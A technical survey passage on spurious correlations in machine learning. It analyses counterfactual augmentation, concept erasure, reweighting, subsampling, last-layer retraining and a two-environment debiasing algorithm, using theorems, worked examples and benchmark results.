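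The annotated sample also has to be balanced. If s has the same correlation with g as in training, the average points along the spurious direction plus ρw∗, and projecting it out removes part of the causal signal. For large B, the remaining signal is g − ρs/B. With unlimited data and ρ = 0.9, a classifier trained on the projected inputs misclassifies 36% of examples from the training distribution, 23% when the correlation vanishes and 7% when it reverses. ERM on the original inputs would make no errors in any of these cases. In data like Waterbirds, comparing backgrounds separately among waterbirds and among landbirds avoids this problem, but requires enough minority examples.

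### Removing a correlation by editing the data

Counterfactual augmentation breaks the spurious correlation by adding edited examples, so it doesn't require finding the spurious directions in the input space. One version changes an example's causal content just enough to flip its label and leaves the rest unchanged. Each spurious feature then appears equally often with both labels.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analyse such edits in a model like model B with unlimited data. An ideal edit moves the causal features from one class's mean to the other's. Least squares on the combined data then puts zero weight on the spurious features, even though no one has identified them.

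The result changes if the edits touch only some of the causal features. The untouched ones keep their values when the label flips, so in the augmented data they are as uncorrelated with the label as the spurious features are, and least squares ignores them as well. Let both signals have squared length 1, let all noise variances be 1, and let the edits cover a share a of the squared causal signal. The weights, up to the split into causal and spurious parts, are then

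- μ_c/2 for the ideal causal-only model;
- (μ_c + μ_s)/3 without augmentation;
- μ_c1/(1 + a) with incomplete edits, where μ_c1 is the edited part of μ_c.

Joshi and He measure the mean squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. Under their assumptions, this error is 1/6 without augmentation and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with incomplete edits, so augmentation does worse when a is below 0.5. The paper gives a threshold of about 0.767, but its stated assumptions give 0.5. Comparing classification errors, which are Q(√a) with augmentation and Q(1/√2) without, also gives 0.5. If the spurious correlation instead reverses in the test data, the model without augmentation performs at chance, and editing even a small part of the causal signal helps.

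They tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edited ones, using one type of edit at a time. The model trained on edits that inserted words was 79% accurate on other insertions, compared with 75% for a model trained on 1,400 unedited examples. On edits involving negation, it was 55% accurate, compared with 69% for the model trained on unedited examples.

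The effect varied. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, training on word replacements raised accuracy on every type of edit tested, including those absent from training. With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, mixing in more types of edits raised accuracy on a different inference dataset. But with more than about 2,000 examples, unedited data gave better results there than edited data. Joshi and He suggest that a larger unedited sample covers more causal features, while the editors keep making the same few kinds of change.

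People can also introduce new shortcuts while editing. Adding a negation word is an easy way to turn a true statement into a contradiction, and negation was more strongly correlated with contradiction in the edited data than in the original data. Models trained on the edited data were about eight percentage points less accurate on test examples where a negation word did not signal contradiction.

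Another kind of augmentation changes the spurious attribute and keeps the label. In *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) give the example of clinical notes, where a caregiver's writing style can correlate with the diagnosis because certain patients see certain staff. Their method generates versions of each note as other caregivers might have written it. If these versions are perfect, the average loss over them estimates the loss on a distribution where style and diagnosis are independent.

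Reweighting, which gives rare combinations of label and attribute more weight, aims at the same distribution. To compare the two, Feder and colleagues bound how far a classifier's error on that distribution can exceed its measured error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most

- √(2d₂ log(1/δ)/n) + d_∞ log(1/δ)/n for reweighting;
- √(log(1/δ)/n) plus the average distance between generated and true counterfactuals, plus a term that vanishes when the counterfactuals are accurate, for augmentation.

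The factors d₂ and d_∞ grow as the label and attribute become more dependent. Feder and colleagues conclude that augmentation with accurate edits reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of d₂.

The size of that gain depends on the definition of d₂. The printed formula divides the training probabilities by those under independence. For a balanced binary attribute, this gives a value that can't exceed 2, and is 1.8 when the attribute agrees with the label 95% of the time. But the variance of a reweighted average depends on the mean squared weight, where each weight is the probability under independence divided by the training probability. This mean is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the attribute and the label, so it is 5.3 in the same example and grows without limit as the minority groups disappear. Both results are upper bounds for a classifier fixed in advance, so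 they suggest an advantage for augmentation but don't prove one.

The second bound also contains an error from badly generated counterfactuals, which more data cannot reduce. In simulations with eight attribute values, Feder and colleagues deliberately moved the spurious part only a fraction of the way to its new value. Augmentation still outperformed reweighting under a strong correlation when the average fraction was 0.2, even though such edits preserve about 80% of the covariance between the label and the spurious part.

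They also tested the method on restaurant reviews, subsampled from a set of 1,755 so that mentioning food correlated with the rating. A language model rewrote the reviews to be more or less concise, using similar reviews as a guide. After the correlation changed, accuracy was 75%, compared with 68% for reweighting and 64% for ERM. Accuracy was only 62% when the model generated extra reviews without that guidance.

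### Many spurious attributes, few causal ones

Editing one causal attribute at a time can help even when there are too many spurious attributes to list. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Such models often learn to give higher scores to long or neatly formatted answers. In the paper's method, Crome, a language model rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to score the better version higher.

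Their theorem covers an idealised form of these edits with d causal and k spurious attributes, all binary. It assumes that

- the true reward is a sparse quadratic function of the causal attributes alone;
- the learned reward may also include spurious attributes and their products with causal ones;
- changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one;
- each edit flips exactly one causal attribute and leaves the others as they were.

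The learner fits the coefficients with a lasso, using the differences between each edited answer and its original as inputs. With n edited pairs, the error in the coefficients, measured as a Euclidean distance, is roughly at most a constant times

R · (1/d + √(log(d + k)/n)),

where R is the sum of the absolute true coefficients outside the largest ones, whose number is proportional to d.

The number of spurious attributes enters only through a logarithm. A spurious attribute has the same value in both versions of an answer, so its own term cancels from the difference and the lasso gives it a coefficient of zero. Only its products with the edited attribute remain. The inputs built from these differences are uncorrelated enough for the lasso to pick out the few that matter.

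Adding more edited pairs does not always remove the error, because the term R/d does not depend on n. R is zero only if the true reward has few enough non-zero coefficients. The theorem also concerns the opposite case from models A and B, in which many weak causal features compete with a few spurious ones. If d is large and every causal feature matters, someone would have to edit each of them.

On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Crome scored 87.8% with one base model, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for an earlier augmentation method. These results do not test the theorem directly, since the full method also trains on pairs of answers to an irrelevant question, labelled as ties. The ties are meant to correct for a violation of the theorem's assumptions: a rewritten answer often changes in length or style as well as accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues found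 that leaving out all the ties made the model less robust.

### The cost of removing the wrong thing

Linear concept erasure removes everything in a model's internal representation that a linear classifier could use to predict a chosen attribute. One such method, LEACE, makes the smallest change that leaves the representation uncorrelated with the attribute. On model A's training distribution, LEACE subtracts from each causal feature the part that s predicts. The remaining causal signal is again g − ρs/B, so erasure damages the causal signal even when s is the right feature to erase.

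The damage can be larger when the chosen attribute is not spurious. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches text datasets for word patterns that correlate with the label, then edits them out to see whether a classifier's predictions change. On IMDB film reviews, it tested eight patterns of sentiment words, including "worst" and "excellent". Editing them out shifted the predicted probabilities of BERT, another pretrained language model, by less than one percentage point on average, and the test classified none of them as a shortcut.

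They then debiased the classifier against these eight patterns anyway. LEACE reduced its accuracy from 92% to 72% on IMDB and from 79% to 63% on a set of tweets. The other methods stayed within half a percentage point of ERM on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the drop to LEACE erasing the whole sentiment subspace, which the task depends on. Individual words can be redundant in a long review, but the directions associated with them also encode the sentiment of the rest of the text. The experiment used one model and one random seed, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

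Erasure had mixed results when the patterns were real shortcuts. On MultiNLI, removing word overlap and negation lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by about 15 percentage points. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments where mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity, erasure raised worst-group accuracy from 59% to 65%. Both results are averages over three seeds.

If it is unclear which features are causal, keeping all of them can be safer than deleting some. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for least squares with two blocks of p features each. One block determines the label, up to noise of variance σ², and the blocks have correlation ρ in training but none at test. When the variances are the same in training and test, the excess test error is

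- σ²p/n after deleting the spurious block;
- 2σ²p/(n(1 − ρ²)) with both blocks kept;
- r(1 + ρ²) + σ²p/n after deleting the causal block, where r is the variance of the true signal.

At ρ = 0.9, keeping both blocks gives about ten times as much error as deleting the right one, but this error shrinks as n grows, while most of the error from deleting the wrong block remains. The last two expressions show that keeping both has the smaller worst-case error once n exceeds σ²p/(r(1 − ρ²)), provided there are enough examples to fit both blocks. With ρ = 0.9 and a signal as strong as the noise, this threshold is about 5.3 examples per feature in a block.

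## Rebalancing the groups: reweighting, subsampling and retraining the last layer

Rebalancing requires only a group label for each training example, whereas deleting a spurious feature requires knowing where it lies in the input. In the version of model B with a hidden attribute, such as the background of a photograph, making the four groups equal in size removes the correlation between that attribute and the label. But the small number of minority examples limits how accurate the rebalanced classifier can be.

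There are three common procedures:

- Reweighting trains on all n examples but divides the loss on each one by its group's share of the training set, so that every group has the same total weight.
- Subsampling keeps the smallest group whole, draws the same number of examples at random from each other group, and runs ERM on the result.
- Last-layer retraining first trains a neural network by ERM. It then freezes everything except the final linear layer and fits a new final layer on a held-out set with equal groups.

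Reweighting and subsampling need group labels for the whole training set, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the held-out set.

### Why reweighting loses its effect

With squared loss, a model that interpolates the training data has zero loss on every example. Reweighting the examples leaves those losses at zero, and gradient descent started at zero still ends at the minimum-norm solution. In model A with fewer examples than parameters, reweighting therefore has no effect on the final classifier.

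With logistic loss, the effect fades during training. Late in training, the loss on an example with label y and score f is close to e^(−yf), and multiplying it by a weight q gives

q·e^(−yf) = e^(−(yf − ln q)).

The weight therefore acts like a fixed shift of ln q in the score. If 5% of the examples are in the minority groups, each gets 19 times the weight of a majority example, which is a shift of about 2.9. This shift matters a lot when scores are near 1 but very little when they are near 100. Sagawa and colleagues point out that on separable data the scores grow without limit, so training converges to the max-margin classifier with or without reweighting.

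Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that retrained last layers had not converged to the max-margin classifier after ten times the standard number of steps. Reweighting can therefore still help with early stopping or a strong penalty. In the four-point example with exponential loss, weighting the groups equally keeps the spurious feature's coefficient at zero throughout training.

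Subsampling does change the limit, because the max-margin problem has one constraint per training example and discarding examples removes constraints. Sagawa and colleagues explain the effect through memorisation, in which a classifier uses noise coordinates to fit individual examples. A classifier based on a clean spurious coordinate has to memorise only the minority examples, so its squared norm grows with their number. One based on a noisier causal coordinate has to memorise a constant fraction of all n examples. When the minority is small enough, the spurious classifier has the smaller norm, and they prove that the max-margin classifier can then have a worst-group error of at least two thirds. In a balanced subsample, the spurious classifier has to memorise half of the examples, so its norm is no longer smaller.

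### The experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds

In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues tested reweighting and subsampling on CelebA, where hair colour correlates with gender. With reweighting, the narrowest network they trained had the lowest worst-group error, 25.6%, while networks wide enough to reach zero training error exceeded 60%. Training a wide network on a balanced subsample containing 3.4% of the data reduced the worst-group error to 15.1%. This network's average error was 11.1%, compared with 11.3% for the narrowest network trained on all the data.

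On Waterbirds, reweighted logistic regression on random projections of a pretrained network's features had a worst-group error of 26.6% with 90 projections and at least 42.4% once the model fitted every training example. Models trained by subsampling, which used 4.6% of the images, improved as the number of projections grew. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, extra width also no longer increased error on the minority groups when the groups were equal in size.

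Later work found a smaller difference between the two procedures. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, compiled worst-group accuracies that Idrissi and colleagues had published in 2022:

| Dataset | Best competing method | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.9% | 85.6% |
| Waterbirds | 87.6% | 89.1% |
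| CivilComments | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| MultiNLI | 78.0% | 68.9% |

The 95% confidence intervals overlap on the first three datasets, and subsampling was clearly worse only on MultiNLI. On CelebA, reweighted ERM did about as well as subsampling, so reweighting does not always fail for neural networks as it did in 2020.

The preferred way of balancing also varies by dataset. Hill and colleagues cite earlier findings that, when balancing classes rather than groups, discarding examples from the larger class could substantially reduce worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, while giving the smaller class more weight could do so on CelebA and CivilComments.

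### Does a larger model always hurt the minority?

Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. In their regression model, the inputs have the same distribution in both groups, but the linear coefficients that determine the labels differ. They fit a random features model by ERM and calculate its limiting error as the number of examples, the input dimension and the number of random features grow in proportion. Once the model interpolates, making it wider reduces the minority's squared error or leaves it unchanged. Pham and colleagues similarly found in experiments that larger networks trained by ERM did not hurt the worst group.

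The two analyses differ in whether the inputs carry information about the group. In Sagawa and colleagues' data, a spurious feature indicates an example's background, and a large model can use it while memorising the exceptions. In Maity and colleagues' data, no input indicates the group, so the mixture acts like a single regression on the average of the two sets of coefficients, with the differences between the groups acting as label noise. Extra width makes fitting this noise less harmful. Sagawa and colleagues also found that width was harmful when they trained with reweighting, which helps small models but has little effect on large ones. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

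Even within Maity and colleagues' setting, the result depends on the model and the measure of error:

- For ordinary linear regression with strong signals, raising d/n can increase the minority's error. Each extra input adds a weight to estimate, whereas widening a random features model leaves the underlying problem the same size.
- In a classification version, width reduced the minority's error when the angle between the two sets of coefficients was acute and increased it when the angle was obtuse.

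Model B has a similar threshold. The labels separate along μ_c + μ_s in the majority group and along μ_c − μ_s in the minority group, and the angle between these directions is obtuse exactly when the spurious signal is stronger than the causal one.

### Requiring larger margins from the minority

Another way to use all the data is to change the margins instead of the loss weights. Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, analyse this approach in the version of model B with a hidden attribute and unit noise variance. Let n₊ and n₋ be the numbers of majority and minority examples, with S = ‖μ_c‖² and T = ‖μ_s‖² as before. Their estimator is the shortest w that satisfies

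w·x_i = y_i/Δ₊ on majority examples and w·x_i = y_i/Δ₋ on minority examples.

Here x_i is the full input. Reducing Δ₋ requires a larger margin on the minority examples, which does change the interpolating solution. Under the paper's assumptions, the max-margin classifier with the same relative margins coincides with this estimator.

The assumptions are that S ≥ T and that, for a large constant C and failure probability δ,

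- n ≥ C log(1/δ);
- S ≥ Cn log(n/δ);
- d ≥ C(S + T)n;
- d ≥ Cn² log(n/δ).

The theorem therefore covers strong signals in very high dimensions. In that regime the noise parts of the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and equally long, and the estimator is close to a weighted sum of the products y_i x_i, with weights 1/Δ. Writing A₊ = n₊/Δ₊ and A₋ = n₋/Δ₋, this sum is

(A₊ + A₋)μ_c + (A₊ − A₋)μ_s + noise.

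With equal margins, the majority examples dominate and most of the spurious part remains. Importance weighting, with Δ₊ = n₊/n and Δ₋ = n₋/n, makes A₊ and A₋ equal, so the spurious part cancels. But the noise has variance n₊/Δ₊² + n₋/Δ₋² in each coordinate, and most of this variance then comes from the few heavily weighted minority examples.

Lai and Muthukumar prove upper and lower bounds on each group's error that match up to constants, including one in the exponent. When S = T, the squared total signal R² = (S + T)² has to be at least of the following order for the error to vanish:

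| Choice of margins | Majority groups | Minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | d/n | dn/n₋² |
| Importance weights | d/n₋ | d/n₋ |

Importance weights reduce the requirement for the minority by a factor of n/n₋ and raise it for the majority by the same factor. With 200 examples, 10 of them in the minority, that factor is 20. In a simulation with these numbers and equal margins, the minority's error stayed above 10% until R² reached about dn/n₋².

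As a worked example, take d = 1,000,000, n = 200, n₋ = 10 and S = T = 300, and treat the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular. The errors are then:

| Method | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|
| Equal margins | below 0.1% | 33% |
| Importance weights | 5% | 3% |
| Subsampling to 20 examples | 9% | 9% |

Importance weighting does better than subsampling because it also uses the extra majority examples. To a first approximation, it is equivalent to having a balanced sample of 4n₊n₋/n examples, or 38 here, compared with 2n₋ = 20 for subsampling. This advantage is always less than a factor of two because n₊/n is below 1, so the minority count determines the rate however many majority examples there are.

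Adding a ridge penalty changes only the constants in these bounds, although a larger penalty reduced the worst-group error in the paper's simulations. Lai and Muthukumar leave open whether a different kind of estimator could improve the trade-off between the groups. One alternative is a two-stage method that does not interpolate, such as the one in *Malign Overfitting*.

### When no method can beat subsampling

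Chatterji and colleagues ask whether any method could make better use of the majority examples. In their setting, the input x is a single number between 0 and 1, the learner knows each example's group, and half of the test examples come from each group. The probability of a label given x is the same in both groups. It is unknown, except that it differs between any two inputs by at most the distance between them.

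The result depends on the overlap ω between the groups' input distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if no input can come from both. For every learning method, some problem in this class produces an expected error that exceeds the lowest possible one by at least

1 / (200·((2 − ω)n₋ + ωn₊)^(1/3)).

If ω is much smaller than n₋/n₊, this bound is of order n₋^(−1/3) even with unlimited majority data. A simple form of subsampling achieves the same rate. It balances the groups, divides the range of x into about n₋^(1/3) intervals, and predicts the most common label in each. Subsampling is therefore minimax optimal, meaning no method has a better worst-case rate. For label shift, where one class is rare in training, Chatterji and colleagues prove the same rate without any condition on overlap.

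The proof of the lower bound divides the range of x into K intervals and places a small bump in one half of each and a matching dip in the other. Their order varies between problems, and the learner has to discover it. Getting the order wrong in one interval adds about 1/K² to the error, while each minority example provides only about 1/K³ of information about that order. With K close to n₋^(1/3), any learner gets a constant fraction of the K intervals wrong, which adds about 1/K to the error.

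To see whether neural networks behave similarly, Chatterji and colleagues trained them on 2,500 images of cats and 500 of dogs, with 20% of each set aside for validation. Adding only dogs raised balanced test accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while adding only cats had little effect or reduced it. Adding both in the original 5:1 ratio raised accuracy by less than 2 points more than adding only dogs. This experiment tests the theorem for label shift and does not involve a spurious feature.

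The bound need not apply to problems with linear structure, because majority examples can then inform predictions for the minority. In model A the groups do not overlap, since every input determines whether s agrees with the true score. But the same d + 1 weights apply in both groups, so without label noise, least squares recovers w∗ from majority examples alone once n reaches d + 1. In Chatterji and colleagues' setting, by contrast, knowing the rule in one part of the range gives little information about the rule elsewhere.

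Lai and Muthukumar's rates show that linearity alone is not enough in model B. Their estimator is not given the location of the spurious signal, so it needs the minority examples to cancel that signal across all d dimensions. If the k spurious coordinates are known, the learner can estimate the d causal weights from all n examples. It then needs the minority examples only to choose the other k weights, and it needs no minority examples if it deletes the spurious coordinates.

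### When subsampling wins and when it loses

Balancing the groups leaves n′ = 2n₋ examples. Maity and colleagues point out that their formulas still apply, except that the majority share becomes one half and the sample ratio falls from n/d to n′/d. Subsampling is better if the benefit of removing the correlation exceeds the harm from losing data.

The averaging classifier, which stands in for ERM with a heavy ridge penalty, gives an explicit condition in model B. Let θ = (n₊ − n₋)/n be the average product of the hidden attribute and the label in training. With unit noise variance, the errors are

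- Q( (S − θT) / √(S + θ²T + d/n) ) for ERM on the minority groups;
- Q( S / √(S + d/n′) ) for subsampling on every group.

When S > θT, subsampling has the lower worst-group error if the second argument of Q is larger than the first. If data are so scarce that d/n is much larger than S and T, this simplifies to

T > S / (1 + √(n′/n)).

With 5% of examples in the minority, subsampling does better only if the spurious signal T exceeds about 76% of the causal signal S. With unlimited data, subsampling does better for any T above zero, because losing examples no longer matters.

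For two cases at an intermediate sample size, take n = d, S = 4 and a 5% minority. The classifiers have these errors:

| Spurious signal | ERM, majority | ERM, minority | Subsampling, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 4 | 0.4% | 44% | 14% |
| T = 1 | 2% | 10% | 14% |

Subsampling performs better when T = 4 but worse on every group when T = 1. The break-even point is about T = 1.5. If the spurious coordinate is known, deleting it and training on all n examples gives an error of 4% at both T = 1 and T = 4.

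Subsampling can also fail because balancing the groups does not always remove the correlation. In model A with ρ = 0.9, about 14% of examples are in the minority, where the spurious feature s and the true score g have opposite signs. Most of these examples have g close to zero, so the average of g² is 0.13 in the minority and 1.15 in the majority. In the majority examples that subsampling keeps, the sizes of s and g are still strongly related, so the correlation between s and g in the balanced sample is 0.78.

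At n = d/2, subsampling therefore reduces the sample ratio from 0.5 to 0.14 but barely weakens the correlation. For minimum-norm least squares with label g and a large spurious feature, subsampling raises the error on the reversed test from 76% to 83%. When the spurious feature is continuous, groups based only on its sign may be too coarse.

### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining uses all the data to learn features and a small balanced set to decide how to weight them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this procedure, which they called deep feature reweighting, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They claimed that it could match or outperform the best existing methods with much less computation, because ERM often learns the causal features well even when its final layer relies on the spurious ones.

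They tested this explanation by training a pretrained network on several versions of Waterbirds and then replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
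| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even a network trained without any minority examples contained the features needed to recognise the birds. It had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and may have learned some of those features there. So Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pairs of images placed one above the other, with an easy digit task as the spurious feature. When the spurious feature was perfectly correlated with the label in training, these networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A logistic regression on their final features, fitted to balanced data, could still recover the causal feature well when it was another digit or an item of clothing. But retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the earlier layers have not learned, and the regression did much less well when the causal feature was whether the image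 showed a car or a truck.

LaBonte and colleagues later found that retraining improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set, and called this a "free lunch". Measurements by Hill and colleagues did not support their initial suspicion that retraining on new examples pushed the last layer towards a max-margin classifier that treated the groups more equally. Convergence to that classifier was too slow, and the smallest margin in a group poorly predicted the group's test accuracy.

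They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 separately in the training and held-out sets, keeping the amount of data in each stage fixed. To make the comparison fair, they trained the ERM models on the held-out examples as well. Retraining gave a significant gain over ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it reduced accuracy when the held-out set was worse balanced. A network retrained at a given ratio had a worst-group accuracy close to that of a network trained by ERM at the same ratio. The correlation between the two accuracies was above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

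Differences in group balance and class balancing explain most of the apparent gain from retraining the last layer. In the earlier Waterbirds experiments, the held-out examples came from the validation set, which has better group balance than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the ERM baseline used a class-balancing method that lowered its worst-group accuracy, leaving more room for improvement. When Hill and colleagues used no class balancing in either stage, retraining gave no clear gain on any of the four datasets.

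A few combinations of class-balancing methods still beat every ERM model by at least one standard deviation, but three random seeds provide only weak evidence of a separate benefit. Equal group sizes are not always best. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, and Hill and colleagues cite a study showing that the best balance for that dataset gives the majority groups more than an equal share.

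## Using two training environments: a proof that debiasing wins and interpolation cannot

Rebalancing requires knowing the spurious attribute of each example. Sometimes the only extra information is where the examples came from, such as which of two hospitals took an X-ray. If the spurious correlation is stronger in one hospital than in the other, comparing the two can expose it. For model B, Wald and colleagues prove that a simple algorithm can use this difference to reach any target error on every admissible test distribution. They also prove that any rule separating the same training data by a fixed margin does no better than guessing on at least one of those distributions.

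### The theorem

Environment 1 supplies N₁ examples with spurious coefficient θ₁, and environment 2 supplies N₂ examples with coefficient θ₂, for a total of n = N₁ + N₂. The signal directions and the noise are the same in both. The learner knows which environment each training example came from. The measure of success is the robust error over all θ from −1 to 1.

Theorem 1 starts from any N₁ and N₂ above 65, θ₁ = 1, a normalised margin m of at most 1/(4√n) and a target error ε. If θ₂ is greater than −N₁m/√(288N₂), there are signal strengths, a noise level and a dimension d > n for which each of these claims holds with probability at least 99%:

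- The two-stage algorithm described below has a robust error of less than ε.
- The averaging classifier separates the data with a margin of more than 1/(4√n).
- Any classifier computed from the data that separates them with margin m has a robust error of at least 1/2.

The last claim treats the directions of μ_c and μ_s as random. It applies to the max-margin classifier and to any method that uses the environment labels, as long as the resulting classifier separates the data with margin m.

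In these problems, some classifiers that separate the data are robust, including μ_c when ε is small enough. In a simulation, Wald and colleagues subtracted the spurious part from every training example before fitting a classifier. For large d, this classifier fitted the training data perfectly and had high robust accuracy. But no rule can reliably pick out a robust classifier from the many others that separate the original data.

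### Why a margin forces reliance on the spurious direction

As before, S and T are the squared causal and spurious signals, here in units of the noise variance σ². Proposition 1, which gives the impossibility result, requires

- S and T to be at most c·d/n;
- T/S ≥ C(1 + √N₂/(N₁m));
- S ≥ C′ n log(1/δ)/(N₁m)².

Here c, C and C′ are constants and δ is the probability of failure. The classifier's alignment with the spurious direction, w·μ_s, is then at least as large as its alignment with the causal direction, w·μ_c, so the robust error is at least one half.

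The proof first shows that the part of w outside the span of the training inputs can be ignored. Given the data, the part of μ_c outside that span points in a uniformly random direction in d − n dimensions. Whatever the learner chooses for this part of w, its inner product with μ_c is about ‖μ_c‖/√(d − n) per unit of length, which is negligible in high dimension. The same holds for μ_s.

That leaves weight vectors built from the training examples. Take unit noise variance and scale w to length 1, so that its part in the span is

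w = (1/√d) Σ a_i y_i x_i.

Let A₁ and A₂ be the sums of the coefficients a_i in the two environments. The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and have length about √d, so the squares of the a_i add up to roughly 1 at most. The alignments are approximately

w·μ_c = (S/√d)(A₁ + A₂) and w·μ_s = (T/√d)(A₁ + θ₂A₂).

For simplicity, let θ₂ = 0, so that environment 2 has no spurious correlation. The margin condition on an example in environment 1 becomes

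a_i + (S/d)(A₁ + A₂) + (T/d)A₁ ≥ m.

Adding this up over environment 1 gives

A₁(1 + N₁(S + T)/d) ≥ N₁m − N₁(S/d)A₂.

The bracket on the left is close to 1 because S and T are small compared with d/n. On the right, A₂ is at most about √N₂, since the squares of its N₂ coefficients sum to at most about 1. The condition on T/S keeps the causal signal too weak for this term to supply much of the margin, so A₁ must be at least a constant multiple of N₁m. The classifier can achieve the margin only by fitting the noise of the examples in environment 1, and each of those examples adds some of μ_s to the weights.

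Examples from environment 2 can dilute this spurious part by adding causal signal, but only by a limited amount. The ratio of the alignments is at least of order

(T/S) · N₁m/(N₁m + √N₂),

which scales as TN₁m/(S√N₂) when √N₂ is the larger term in the denominator. Wald and colleagues reach the lower bound on A₁ through convex duality, with a choice of multipliers that amounts to adding up the constraints.

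The theorem limits how negative θ₂ can be because a negative θ₂ would let environment 2 cancel the spurious part as well as dilute it. This limit also explains why the theorem does not contradict Lai and Muthukumar's result that an importance-weighted interpolating classifier can have a low error in every group. Their minority group is like an environment with θ₂ = −1. When the minority is small, the classifier has a margin of about √N₂/N₁ on the majority, and at that margin the theorem applies only if θ₂ is above about −0.06. The theorem covers θ₂ = −1 only if N₁ is more than 4,600 times N₂.

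### The two-stage algorithm

The algorithm, called Algorithm 1 in the paper, splits each environment's data in half at random. In the first stage, it averages yx over one half of each environment. This gives two weight vectors,

w₁ = μ_c + θ₁μ_s + noise and w₂ = μ_c + θ₂μ_s + noise.

The second stage uses the other halves to choose two numbers, v₁ and v₂, for the classifier w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂. It requires the average score on examples with y = +1 to be the same in both environments, which is a version of the fairness criterion called equal opportunity. In expectation, the difference between those averages is (θ₁ − θ₂) w·μ_s, so making it zero removes the spurious alignment whenever θ₁ and θ₂ differ. Apart from noise, this means v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0.

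This is one linear equation in two unknowns. Fixing the larger of |v₁| and |v₂| at 1 leaves two solutions that differ only in sign, and the algorithm picks the one for which y times the score has the higher average on the second halves.

For θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0, the ideal solution is v₁ = 0 and v₂ = 1, so the algorithm discards w₁. For θ₂ = 0.5, it is v₁ = −0.5 and v₂ = 1. Subtracting half of w₁ removes the spurious part but also removes half of the causal part.

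The same constraint would be useless if the learner imposed it on all the weights using the data it had already fitted. A minimum-norm solution that fits every label exactly has an average score of 1 on the positive examples in both environments, so it satisfies the constraint while still relying on the spurious direction. The second stage chooses only v₁ and v₂, so it cannot fit the noise of individual examples.

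Splitting the data matters for a related reason. The noise in w₁ has an inner product of about σ²d/N₁ with the average noise of the examples used to compute it. Its inner product with the average noise of new examples is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its typical size is only σ²√d/N₁, ignoring factors of two, which is a thousand times smaller when d = 1,000,000.

### How many examples the algorithm needs

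Proposition 2 assumes that θ₁ and θ₂ differ by more than 0.1. Let N_min be the size of the smaller environment. Up to constants and factors that depend on log(1/δ), the robust error is at most ε if N_min is at least of the order of log(1/δ) and of each of the following:

- Q⁻¹(ε)²·d/S², which makes the causal direction accurate enough;
- √d/S and √d/T, which limit the noise in the second stage;
- T/S², which matters if the spurious signal is much stronger than the causal one.

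The first requirement is the same as the averaging classifier's after the spurious coordinate is deleted exactly, except that N_min replaces n. The algorithm can therefore do about as well as a learner who knows the spurious direction but has data only from the smaller environment.

The condition on √d/T requires a spurious signal that is not too weak. Otherwise the constraint mostly reflects noise, and the algorithm may choose v₁ close to −v₂, which cancels the causal signal. ERM would be safer in that case because a weak spurious signal does it little harm.

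Take d = 1,000,000, N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100, θ₁ = 1, θ₂ = 0, S = 300 and T = 1,200. Treating the noise vectors as exactly perpendicular, and allowing for a typical sampling error in the constraint, gives these errors:

| Method | Error at θ = 0 | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 900 examples | below 0.1% | above 99.9% |
| Two-stage algorithm | 2% | 3% |
| Average over environment 2 only | 0.2% | 0.2% |
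| Spurious direction deleted, all 900 examples | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |

The two-stage algorithm bases its weights almost entirely on 50 examples, which are half of environment 2. Someone who knew that environment 2 had no spurious correlation could use all 100 of its examples and make far fewer errors. The algorithm beats averaging over all 900 examples only if θ at test time is below about −0.19. Its advantage is large if the correlation reverses, but averaging works better if the correlation disappears.

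The algorithm does much worse when the environments are more alike. Changing θ₂ from 0 to 0.5 raises its robust error from 3% to roughly 27%, because the causal signal in w halves while the sampling error in the constraint doubles. In the general version of Proposition 2, the number of examples needed for an accurate causal direction grows as 1/(θ₁ − θ₂)².

### Simulations and Waterbirds

Wald and colleagues ran simulations with the same sample sizes and coefficients, and with a spurious signal vector twice as long as the causal one. They increased d while setting S proportional to √(d/n), and repeated each setting with 15 random seeds. The comparison included ERM and five methods that use environment labels, among them IRM and group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss of any environment.

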